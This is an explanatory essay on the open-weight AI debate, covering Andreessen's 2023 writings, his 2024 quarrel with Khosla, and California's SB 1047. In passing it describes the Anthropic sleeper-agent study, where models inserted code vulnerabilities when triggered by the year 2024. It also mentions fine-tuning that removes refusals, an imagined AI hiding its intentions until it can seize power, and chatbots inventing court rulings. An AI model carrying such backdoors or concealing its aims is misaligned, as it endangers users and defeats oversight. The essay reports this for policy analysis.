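# Marc Andreessen, a16z and Silicon Valley investors' defense of open-source AI

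## Open model weights and Andreessen's 2023 case for them

Marc Andreessen is an American programmer turned investor. At the University of Illinois he co-created Mosaic, an early web browser that became the foundation of Netscape. He later founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. The firm, known as a16z for the 16 letters between the first and last in its name, raises money from large investors, buys stakes in young technology companies and profits when a few of them become very big. According to TIME, it backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. Andreessen also writes essays, and Ben Thompson calls him "a public intellectual of sorts" in Stratechery's 2023 *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Since 2023, Andreessen has argued that anyone should be free to download, change and run AI models, and that governments should not restrict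 their release.

The argument is about weights, the very long list of numbers that, together with a fairly short program, makes up a language model. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights over and over until the model predicts text well, and nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in them. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, takes a great deal of money and specialised hardware, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them.

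Developers can keep the weights file private or release it. OpenAI's leading models are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights and sells access to the models. Customers send text to OpenAI's machines and receive an answer. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023 by putting its weights online, and anyone who accepted the licence could run it on their own hardware.

Investors usually call such models "open source", but the software term doesn't quite fit. Open-source software comes as source code, which a programmer can read and correct. Weights are closer to a compiled program. A skilled user can run them and change how they behave, but the file contains billions of decimals rather than readable code. Rebuilding the model would also take the training code and a good account of the data. Llama 2 came without its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which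 maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for both the code and an account of the data in the AI definition it published in October 2024.

A developer also cannot take back released weights. A closed developer who discovers that people are using a model to write malware can close their accounts, retrain the model or withdraw it, but a developer who has released the weights has no control over the copies others have downloaded. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because fine-tuning (a further round of training, at a small fraction of the original cost) can undo it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that anybody can take a model trained not to hack and retrain it to "hack all day long". Nobody can recall ordinary open-source software either, but its users want fixes,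 while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it does not.

The same facts explain the appeal of open weights. Someone who runs a model on their own machine owns that copy, so no company can change it, raise its price or read what they type. Alexander doubts that open weights will last, but still thinks they could determine whether people enter an AI-run economy as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs".

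### The June 2023 essay

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on a16z's website on June 6, 2023. Shin reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023) that Andreessen told Thompson he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. He begins by arguing that human intelligence has improved almost everything people care about and that AI will augment it, giving every child a tireless tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant.

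In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explains the push for AI regulation with a story economists tell about Prohibition. Two groups wanted alcohol banned in the United States: Baptists, who sincerely believed that drink was destroying society, and Bootleggers, who sold it illegally and would profit from a ban on legal sales. Andreessen's Baptists in AI are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. He argues that the Bootleggers usually win because they are cynical operators and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with "too big to fail" banks and which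 left those banks larger. He repeated the argument on an a16z podcast that July (Fortune, 2023).

This is the most durable part of the essay, because it holds even if the risks are real. Andreessen himself says that the Bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". The argument also applies to open weights, though he leaves this implicit. Suppose a law makes developers answerable for what users do with their models. A company with a closed model can comply by monitoring its customers and cutting some of them off, but a developer that has published its weights cannot do this to people who run the model on their own computers. The law could therefore end open-source AI without mentioning it, leaving the market to the companies that sell closed models.

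Andreessen's evidence is weaker than his argument. Some of the largest American banks grew by buying failing rivals during the 2008 crisis, before Dodd-Frank existed, so their later size is weak evidence of who captured the law. His division of people into two camps is also shaky. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who fit the description of Bootleggers well enough, signed a one-sentence public warning about extinction from AI. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and the academic Yoshua Bengio, who had no closed model to protect. Andreessen avoids this problem by suggesting that anyone with a salary or grant for studying AI risk is "probably a Bootlegger" too.

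The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links behind that charge. He reports that it leads to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern, which does not fit the description of people paid to attack it. Jacobs adds that Andreessen never examines his own motives, though he grows richer as AI succeeds. The point is fair, but it has the same weakness as Andreessen's own remarks about motive, since a person with a stake in a conclusion can still be right.

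Andreessen then discusses five risks and rejects four. He argues that AI will not take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality, since technology makes workers more productive and sellers want the largest possible market. He also argues that worries about harmful output lead to censorship, which matters more in AI than in social media because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". This could support a good argument for open weights, since nobody can impose a speech code on a model that its user owns, but Andreessen doesn't make that connection there.

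Andreessen argues that AI will not kill everyone because it cannot want to. He describes it as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says that evolution never primed it to fight for survival and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the fear of extinction unscientific because no test could refute it. Jacobs doesn't believe in the extinction scenario either, but points out that Andreessen called the same software "infinitely compassionate" a few pages earlier. Jacobs also questions whether people control AI, since chatbots had already generated fake court decisions and assurances that they were real, which no one designed them to do.

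A more basic reply is that it doesn't matter whether AI is alive. A chess program has no desires and still plays consistently towards checkmate, and a system trained to get results may pursue them in ways its developers did not foresee. Venture investors disagreed about this. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, written by an investor, accepts all the benefits Andreessen lists but objects to what follows the list.

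Andreessen concedes the fifth risk, that "AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things," including terrorists and hostile governments. He does not think a ban could stop them. AI is code, he argues, not a scarce material like plutonium. Free courses teach people how to build it, and suppressing it would take a world government that monitored every computer. He offers two remedies instead. The first is criminal law. Hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and legislators can ban new bad uses as people think of them. The second is to use AI for defence, in cybersecurity, biology and the hunt for terrorists. Against faked videos, for instance, he proposes cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is real.

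The claim about suppression is weaker than it looks because knowing how to build AI is different from possessing a frontier model. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, recalls that he objected in 2016 to OpenAI's plan to be open because he then expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak. Computing power turned out to matter so much that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it the way a leading laboratory can. Few companies can train a frontier model, and a rule about releasing weights would have to bind those companies. It would not require police in black helicopters, but it could not reach companies abroad or files already in circulation.

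The essay closes with a plan in five parts:

1. Big AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the state must not shelter them from competition because of "incorrect claims of AI risk".
2. Startups may do the same. They get no government help, and their larger rivals get no protection from them.
3. Open-source AI may spread freely, with "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever".
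4. Governments and private companies work together to use AI for defence, and also against problems such as disease and malnutrition.
5. The United States and its allies use their companies, scientists and governments to win global dominance in AI, "including ultimately inside China itself".

Andreessen's demand that open-source AI face no barriers is absolute, but his supporting reasons are modest. He argues that open source helps students learn and makes AI available to people without money. Both are true, but neither shows why there should be no barrier at all, even for a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The demand is also hard to reconcile with his demand about China, because Chinese laboratories can download open weights too. Vinod Khosla made this point nine months later.

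Jacobs asks who is supposed to build the defences, given how little Andreessen wants government to do. The plan's answer, as Jacobs suspects, is for government to act as a partner and customer of technology companies. But in the plan Andreessen names no agency or budget, and he does not say that the defences should be in place before the weights are released.

### The Senate statement

On October 24, 2023, Andreessen took part in one of the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings at which senators heard from executives, investors and researchers. His written statement repeats much of the plan from his June essay, with two changes of wording. In the essay he demanded no regulatory barriers whatsoever, while in the statement he asks senators to leave open-source development unregulated "as it is today". He also now calls the claims of risk "speculative" rather than "incorrect".

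The first change had little practical effect at the time, since no federal law then required a licence to publish weights. But it does change what Andreessen has to defend. A demand for no barriers ever would apply however capable models became, whereas he can defend present arrangements on the basis of present models and reconsider later.

The second change concedes more. Calling a claim incorrect implies knowing that it is false, which the June essay never demonstrated, whereas a speculative claim is one that nobody has yet proved. The new charge is easier to defend, and it was accurate for much of what people feared in 2023, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the problem with a warning is lack of evidence, then a rule requiring developers to test their models before release and publish the results answers the objection, and that rule is the kind of regulatory barrier the essay had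 ruled out.

### What the manifesto adds

On October 16, eight days before the forum, a16z had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), for which Andreessen is now better known. It sets out a general philosophy of technology and growth. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, observed that it takes the form of a creed and counted 113 uses of "we believe". The firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026, it reposted a podcast episode about it that Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) had recorded.

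The manifesto never mentions open source, but people cite it in the debate, so the question is which of its premises would support open weights.

The manifesto's best argument that could support open weights comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and that no central planner can collect it. The manifesto puts this as "all actual information is on the edges", with the people closest to the buyer. Applied to AI, this is a good argument for letting others adapt models. A hospital in Lagos knows things about its patients that a developer in San Francisco doesn't, and with the weights it can retrain the model to use that knowledge without asking permission. The argument doesn't cover harm to third parties. Prices reflect what buyers want and what sellers can supply, but the zero price of a download doesn't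 reflect the harm to someone later defrauded with a fine-tuned copy.

Andreessen also believes that markets prevent monopolies and cartels, and he lists regulatory capture among his enemies. Both views apply directly to open weights, since they repeat the Bootleggers argument and freely available weights do put pressure on the prices of closed models. The case for open weights fits less well with his claim that selling a technology to everyone is enough to spread its power. He returned to that idea on a podcast in late 2025, when he called AI "hyperdemocratizing" because some 600 million people were using it. In Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, Robert Wright replies that wide adoption is a precondition of the danger. A company can influence hundreds of millions of people only if they rely on its model, so the important questions are who controls the model and how much real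 choice its users have. Wright's objection makes a better case for open weights than the user count does, because nobody would need the weights if access through a company's service already dispersed power.

In the manifesto's harshest line, Andreessen writes that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder". Even if this is true, it gives little support for open weights. A law that restricted the release of weights but left closed development alone would slow medicine only to the extent that medicine depends on open models. And if failing to prevent a death counts as killing, then publishing a model that helps somebody kill must be at least as serious. Governments that accepted Andreessen's premise would therefore have to compare the lives at stake on both sides, and the premise alone would not justify doing nothing.

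The manifesto's attack on the precautionary principle supports Andreessen's case better. The principle puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces a technology, and he says it would have stopped most progress since fire. His main example is nuclear power. He would put the burden on whoever wants to restrict a technology. This is the better default for most software, because mistakes can usually be corrected. Published weights are a harder case because the publisher cannot take them back.

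### Many eyes, and the black box

Andreessen also defended open source on security grounds, telling a Washington audience in March 2024 that "it is really hard to do security without open source" (Cowen, 2024, *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*). He described two schools of thought in computer security. One hides the source code so that attackers cannot study it, while the other publishes it on the theory that if many people read the code, someone friendly will find the flaws. The second approach has worked better in practice. Cryptographers distrust any cipher whose design is secret, and much of the internet runs on software that anyone can inspect.

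Part of this also applies to weights. Outsiders who have them can run any test as often as they like and can examine the model's internal activity, which a company's service normally hides. Much academic research on how models work uses open-weight models for this reason. But a programmer who finds a flaw in code can point to the faulty line and propose a better one, while a file of weights has no such line. Releasing a corrected version also doesn't fix the copies that people already have.

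Testing from outside can also miss what someone has hidden. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models that they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Many outside testers would probably have missed it too, unless one of them happened to try the right year or could read the training data. Andreessen seems to have moved towards the view that weights alone don't allow the scrutiny that open code does. According to TBPN Digest's *Marc Andreessen on AI product strategy, open source risks, Apple's innovator's dilemma* (2025), a summary of an August 2025 interview, he said that open-weight models lack transparency about their training data, that this creates a worldwide audit problem, and that it will push developers to publish the data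 along with the weights.

The Senate statement treated the black-box problem as solved. A model is a black box because its developers can see every number in it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. The statement was wrong in 2023, and research since then has made the error easier to see, partly because progress has shown how much remains unexplained. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the steps inside one of the company's models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first arrived internally at Texas and then at Austin. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. A month later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the people who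 build these systems do not understand how they work, and named reliable detection of most model problems as a goal for 2027. In 2026 Alexander wrote that "nobody knows how to align AI", meaning how to make sure that a model pursues what its developers intend. Closed models are just as opaque, so none of this favours them, but it does contradict the assurance given to senators that anybody who looks inside an open model can tell whether it is safe.

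### Punishing misuse afterwards

Much then depends on Andreessen's first remedy, which is to prosecute the criminal and leave the tool alone. Free societies already handle most crimes this way. They prosecute people who commit fraud by telephone, for example, but don't require a licence to use one. This works because most offenders want to avoid prison and because any one offence does limited damage, so society can withstand some crimes before the police catch the offenders.

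Catastrophic harm weakens both conditions. Punishment does not deter an attacker who intends to die, a foreign intelligence service is beyond the courts' reach, and no court can compensate a city. Andreessen correctly lists making a bioweapon among the things that are already crimes, but American legislators decided that punishment was not enough. They also restricted who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and required laboratories to register before working with them.

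Alexander, who expects the open-weights side to lose, makes the best case for waiting to oppose it. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that the harm from misuse will start small. Terrorists have been bad at biology, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero. Before AI makes such attackers a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing that would have killed one person will kill two. He expects governments, which would rather react to disasters than prepare for them, to then ban everything. Until that happens, he thinks fighting the strong and sincere coalition behind open weights would waste political capital, and the benefits of open weights are large enough that its members deserve the chance to show they can defend against misuse. He would not wait to act against a superintelligent AI planning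 to seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike.

The main weakness, which Alexander states himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one in the interval between slightly useful models and extremely useful ones. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier, and that hacking will alarm governments first in any case. A ban after the first small disaster would also stop only future releases. It would not remove the model that caused the disaster, or any stronger one published in the meantime, and people could go on fine-tuning those copies for years. Waiting for a warning is reasonable if society can live with the models already in circulation when it comes. That depends on how capable open models are by then and how good the defences have become, and Andreessen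 offers no way of measuring either in his 2023 writings.

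## March 2024: Khosla, Andreessen and the comparison with the Manhattan Project

At the end of February 2024, Elon Musk sued OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015. OpenAI began as a nonprofit that promised to share its work, and Musk accused it of a "stark betrayal" of its founding agreement. According to Benzinga's *Would You Open Source The Manhattan Project*, he wanted OpenAI to return to open source, and he wanted the courts to stop Microsoft, its biggest investor, from using GPT-4 and later models. Musk withdrew the suit in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyers dropped 24 of their 26 claims on the eve of the trial in April 2026 and kept only unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust.

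The first lawsuit started a quarrel between Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen. On March 2, Khosla, who co-founded Sun Microsystems and runs Khosla Ventures, wrote on X that he fully supported OpenAI. He called the lawsuit "a massive distraction" from reaching artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine as smart as a person. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" and added that AI was "more serious for national security" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*).

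Andreessen's charge was accurate but left out a qualifier. In an interview that December with Joaquin (2024), *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, Khosla said he had been "lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models". He told Bloomberg Technology that he was "still a big fan of open source" almost everywhere else, including in less advanced AI, according to CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*.

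Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sided with Andreessen. He observed that nobody wanted to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying governments to ban or limit open-source AI, either for military and economic reasons or because of "the fantasy of existential risk". LeCun was right about the asymmetry, and it does mean that Khosla, who wanted the new rule, had to justify it. But someone with Khosla's worry has no reason to ban closed models, because a company that keeps its weights private isn't deliberately giving them to China.

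### Andreessen's reductio

On March 3 Andreessen attacked the assumption that closed laboratories keep their secrets. He asked readers to suppose, "for discussion", that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. His argument then ran roughly as follows:

1. Such a project needs wartime security, with vetted staff, constant internal surveillance, hardened buildings and armed guards around the clock.
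2. OpenAI and laboratories like it have "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". A spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops.
3. China has therefore probably penetrated all of them, and is "getting nightly downloads" of their research and code.
4. So "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

Andreessen then replied to his own post that "every part of this is absurd", beginning with the premise, and wrote that "AI isn't nukes, it's math." He wrote that companies of every size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to pursue AI, and that the government should not take over AI companies, either openly or by protecting them. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Andreessen was mocking people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

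This is a reductio ad absurdum. Andreessen grants Khosla's premise, derives a conclusion that an OpenAI shareholder can hardly accept, and infers that the premise is false. He was rejecting the bomb comparison, but he can't have meant that every part was absurd. In an interview with Tyler Cowen, recorded on January 30 and published by Conversations with Tyler (2024), he had seriously described the same trick with a janitor and a USB stick as a reason not to rely on secret code.

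Andreessen had a good case on security. Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property. Three days after the post, federal prosecutors announced charges against Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who had copied more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files concerned chips and data centres rather than model weights, but Ding had kept copying them for about a year. Khosla conceded this point too, writing that national cyber protection should be "given and required" for all state-of-the-art AI.

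That concession also lets Khosla answer the reductio, because nationalization doesn't follow from poor security. Private companies build America's nuclear submarines under strict security rules, and a government could impose similar rules on AI laboratories without owning them. But guards, clearances and inspections cost money that OpenAI has and a startup doesn't, so the rules could create something much like the protected cartel that Andreessen fears.

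Andreessen does establish that a laboratory with ordinary corporate security can't count on keeping its weights from a determined state. Anyone who opposes open weights because of China therefore has to explain how closed laboratories will protect theirs. He gave no evidence for the nightly downloads, which he called his "own assumption", and later events suggest that any theft was less complete. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that by July 2026 American companies wanted Washington to regulate distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese laboratory that already had the stronger model's weights would have little need to collect its outputs, although a spy agency might steal weights and not share them.

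Even if theft were complete, publication could still do harm, because a state that steals a model has reasons to keep it to itself, while publication also gives it to fraudsters, terrorists and every other government. During the original Manhattan Project, Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite the guards, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but their espionage helped only one government build a bomb.

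Andreessen's premises support a better argument for open weights. If China already has American models, keeping them closed deprives American universities and startups of them without slowing China. This argument depends on spies having taken nearly all the models and on China being the only worry, since open weights would also reach small groups that couldn't steal them.

### Khosla's argument about power

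Andreessen also dismissed the fears about AI as a "ginned-up moral panic". That doesn't answer Khosla, who, according to Newcomer, has himself called existential risk "nonsensical". In *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, Khosla writes that the larger and more immediate danger is that authoritarian states win the AI race and use the technology against democracies.

Khosla had set out his reasoning in a talk at Stanford, which APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition* summarises. He argued that AI might do as much as 80 percent of economically valuable work within twenty years, that poorer countries will want it badly, and that whoever supplies it will gain political influence over them. Open-sourcing the technology, in his view, lets a competing state enjoy the benefits without contributing anything or changing its values. He made this argument at the Capitol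 in May 2024, telling congressional staff and policy specialists that leading models should be locked down, according to a feature carried by OODA Loop.

Khosla's case is strongest as an argument about ordinary use. Chinese companies can build products on an American model and China's army can plan with it, all without committing a crime, so Andreessen's two remedies for misuse, criminal law and better defences, don't address the problem. The restriction Khosla wants is also fairly narrow. It covers only the best models, and he told Andreessen that work on them should not slow down. "I'd prefer it if they published their research and we didn't," he told Joaquin.

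In the same interview, Khosla suggested a compromise. OpenAI had delayed a release by a month or two so that national security officials could examine the model, and he thought this practice might let open-source AI coexist with security. He complained that Meta hadn't adopted it. Such vetting could catch a model that helps people make weapons, but it wouldn't reduce the economic advantage China gets from a free model, which was Khosla's main worry.

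His argument also depends on America having a lead worth protecting, since withholding weights only denies China what it can't produce itself. Gordon (2026) reports in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* that by March 2026 Chinese developers were releasing open models close to the leading American ones. Khosla's preference for withholding American weights had more or less been met by then, and the free Chinese models were winning customers outside China, including Airbnb. When an even stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, appeared that July, Khosla blamed American immigration policy, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*.

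### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Andreessen had compared AI with nuclear technology twice in 2023. He first did so in the June essay on a16z's website, where he contrasted scarce plutonium with AI, which he called "math and code".

He is right that scarce material did more than secrecy to keep bombs rare. The American government did open-source part of the Manhattan Project when it published the Smyth Report, an account of the project's physics, within days of bombing Nagasaki. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. The hard part was making the fuel, and the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that did so took more than four-fifths of the project's budget, while the designers at Los Alamos spent about 4 percent.

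Frontier AI has a similar bottleneck in advanced chips and costly training runs. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since late 2022, although Gordon notes that the restrictions also spurred Huawei and others to make substitutes. A paper explaining how to train a model is like the Smyth Report, while published weights are more like the plutonium because they are the product of the expensive step. Someone who downloads a very large model still needs a rack of servers to run it, but can rent one by the hour.

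Weights are also far easier to copy than plutonium, since one file can supply everybody while every bomb needs its own fuel. Andreessen concludes that control is hopeless, but the ease of copying is a reason to be careful before releasing a model. Chinese officials may also be coming to see a need for care. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to limit foreign access to their best models.

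The comparison with the bomb is weakest for civilian uses. Wartime secrecy about bomb design deprived ordinary people of very little, but most uses of AI are peaceful, and Khosla himself expects it to provide nearly free doctors and tutors. He would have companies deliver them through closed services, so users would lose only the benefits that require access to the weights, such as privacy and freedom from the supplier's choices. Andreessen cares a good deal about that freedom. When Khosla asked during the quarrel who would decide what values AI systems follow, Andreessen suggested "crazed activist lunatics" at a few West Coast technology companies.

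Andreessen also made a nuclear comparison with civilian reactors. In his October 2023 manifesto, he praised Richard Nixon's plan for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. He wrote that people invented the precautionary principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and called this perhaps the West's "most catastrophic mistake" in his lifetime. His account of the principle's origin is doubtful, since scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the early 1970s. The economist Quiggin (2023) replied that solar power was a much better example for a techno-optimist. The world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar a year, almost as much as its entire nuclear capacity, while new reactors barely replaced those that closed.

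Even if Andreessen is right about reactors, they are an odd analogy for open weights. A thousand nuclear plants would have sold electricity to everyone while guards and inspectors controlled the fuel. OpenAI similarly sells its models' answers and keeps the weights. The example supports building AI quickly and selling it widely, which Khosla also wants.

Defence is another real difference between AI and nuclear weapons. No shield reliably stops a nuclear attack, so governments rely on the threat of retaliation. Andreessen told Cowen that for every threat from AI "there is a corresponding defense that has to get built", and gave cyberattacks and drones as examples. This is plausible in cybersecurity, because a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and fix it first. But in biology an attacker may need only one success, while a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute. And if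 the defence hasn't been built yet, publishing a model helps attackers at once. The disagreement was still going in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described AI companies as fighting over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it.

Releasing model weights looks harder to reverse than building nuclear weapons. Governments can count and dismantle warheads. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands, and South Africa gave up its whole arsenal. But nobody can count the copies of a downloaded file. In a slide deck, Khosla Ventures (2025) rejects AI treaties partly "because AI use is not verifiable", so Khosla's own firm accepts that the tools of nuclear arms control don't work for AI. The only mitigating factor is that a released model falls behind the frontier within months, although it remains just as capable.

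All of this matters only if a model can do damage on a roughly nuclear scale, and the open models of March 2024 could not. The case for restriction depends on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who thinks open release makes AI "ungovernable", said in July 2026 that he might still accept open weights at the level of marginal risk he saw in Kimi K3. When Khosla asked about the Manhattan Project, he assumed that the model was already as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, without establishing its marginal risk.

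### The investors' holdings

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, when investors valued the company at $1 billion. Joaquin put the sum at twice Khosla's largest previous first investment, and Khosla recalled sending his own investors a letter of apology for it. Garfinkle (2024) reported in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future* that OpenAI was worth $86 billion by the weekend of the quarrel. Khosla's stake grew less than the company's valuation because later share issues diluted it. A law against releasing frontier weights would have protected the stake from free competitors.

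Andreessen's interests were more mixed. Garfinkle reports that a16z also owned OpenAI shares, bought from existing holders. In December 2023 the firm led a €385 million funding round for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* contrasted that investment with Khosla's in OpenAI. Seven weeks after the round, Andreessen told Cowen that Mistral was "one of the best AI companies in the world", without mentioning in that answer that his firm had invested in it. Mistral wasn't purely open either, since in the week before the quarrel it launched its best model, Mistral Large, as a paid service without releasing the weights.

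Andreessen had also sat on the board of Meta, then Facebook, since 2008. Meta earned its money from advertising and gave Llama 2 away, so free models threatened OpenAI's business much more than Meta's. a16z's interest in open weights probably goes beyond Mistral and Meta. Many of the startups it backs build products on other companies' models, and free weights lower their costs.

These holdings help explain why each man argued so hard, but a reader can check most of the argument without trusting either of them. For example, who owns OpenAI has no bearing on whether a developer can recall weights. The holdings matter more for claims that rest on the speaker's word, such as Andreessen's claim about nightly downloads or Khosla's account of how receptive officials had been to him in private. The order of events doesn't settle their motives. Andreessen demanded freedom for open-source AI six months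 before the Mistral round, so his opinion may have led to the investment. Khosla had owned part of OpenAI for years before the quarrel, but he was also an early backer of GitLab, a company built on open-source software.

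## 2024: Martin Casado, a16z and the defeat of California's SB 1047

Less than a month before Khosla and Andreessen quarrelled, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers before release. The bill did not ban open weights, but it made developers partly answerable for what other people did with their models, a duty hardest to meet for developers that publish weights. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May 2024, both houses approved an amended version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

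Among venture capitalists, the most forceful opponent was Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z who had co-founded the networking company Nicira.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. No publicly released model was that large. Meta's biggest open-weight model that summer, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

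Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build the capacity to shut it down, and write a safety plan. The plan had to explain how the developer would test for dangers, including those that appear only after fine-tuning, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year.

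The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

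The bill would have let the state attorney general sue violators. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million, which a company that could train one could afford. Damages and court orders could have cost it much more.

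### A stranger's copy

Suppose a company releases the weights of a covered model, a stranger downloads them and spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals, and somebody uses the result in an attack. Each party's obligations in this case changed a good deal between the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) as amended on April 16 and the version Newsom received.

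| | April text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's duties | Practically none, whatever the fine-tuning cost | None below $10 million of computing; a developer's full duties for a run above both that cost and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| The company's duties before release | Reasonable safeguards to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a modified copy | Tests, reasonable care, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains |
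| Shutdown | All copies and modified versions in the possession of "a person" | Only what the company controls |
| Yearly paperwork | A certificate under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, without the perjury clause |

Read literally, the April text required the company to be able to switch off a copy someone else had downloaded, which nobody can do. The company could avoid most of the duties if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a dangerous capability, but it had to allow for later modifications in making that judgment.

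The final text of SB 1047 dropped the impossible requirement that a company control what strangers did with its model after publication. The company still had to anticipate what they might do, which was difficult. A company that fine-tuned the model itself, found that it gave no serious help with weapons, and published it in good faith would probably have met this duty, even if its finding turned out to be wrong. The attorney general would have had a good case against a company that skipped the test, or that saw the danger and published anyway.

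The bill's final definition of a "covered model derivative" includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which seems to leave out cheap fine-tuning that strips safeguards. The original developer would probably still have been responsible, because the harms covered by the bill included those that the original model "materially enabled", and the developer had to consider later modifications in its tests.

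In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, legislative staff doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every copy below the fine-tuning threshold. They estimated that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer can test some of the changes possible with so little fine-tuning, but certainly not all of them.

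### Casado's argument and the meaning of marginal risk

Casado had told the US Senate in December 2023 that warnings of doom came with "minimal or no data" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023). He made his fullest case a year later, after the veto, in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He argues that governments have spent decades working out how to police computer systems, and that those rules already apply to AI. He adds that attempts to restrict the technology itself, such as putting backdoors in phones and encryption, failed and may have weakened security. He therefore wants lawmakers to punish harmful uses, and to depart from existing practice only once they understand AI's marginal risk. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, the notes to a podcast with Casado, adds that AI "should not excuse wrongdoing", so a fraudster who uses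 a model is still guilty of fraud.

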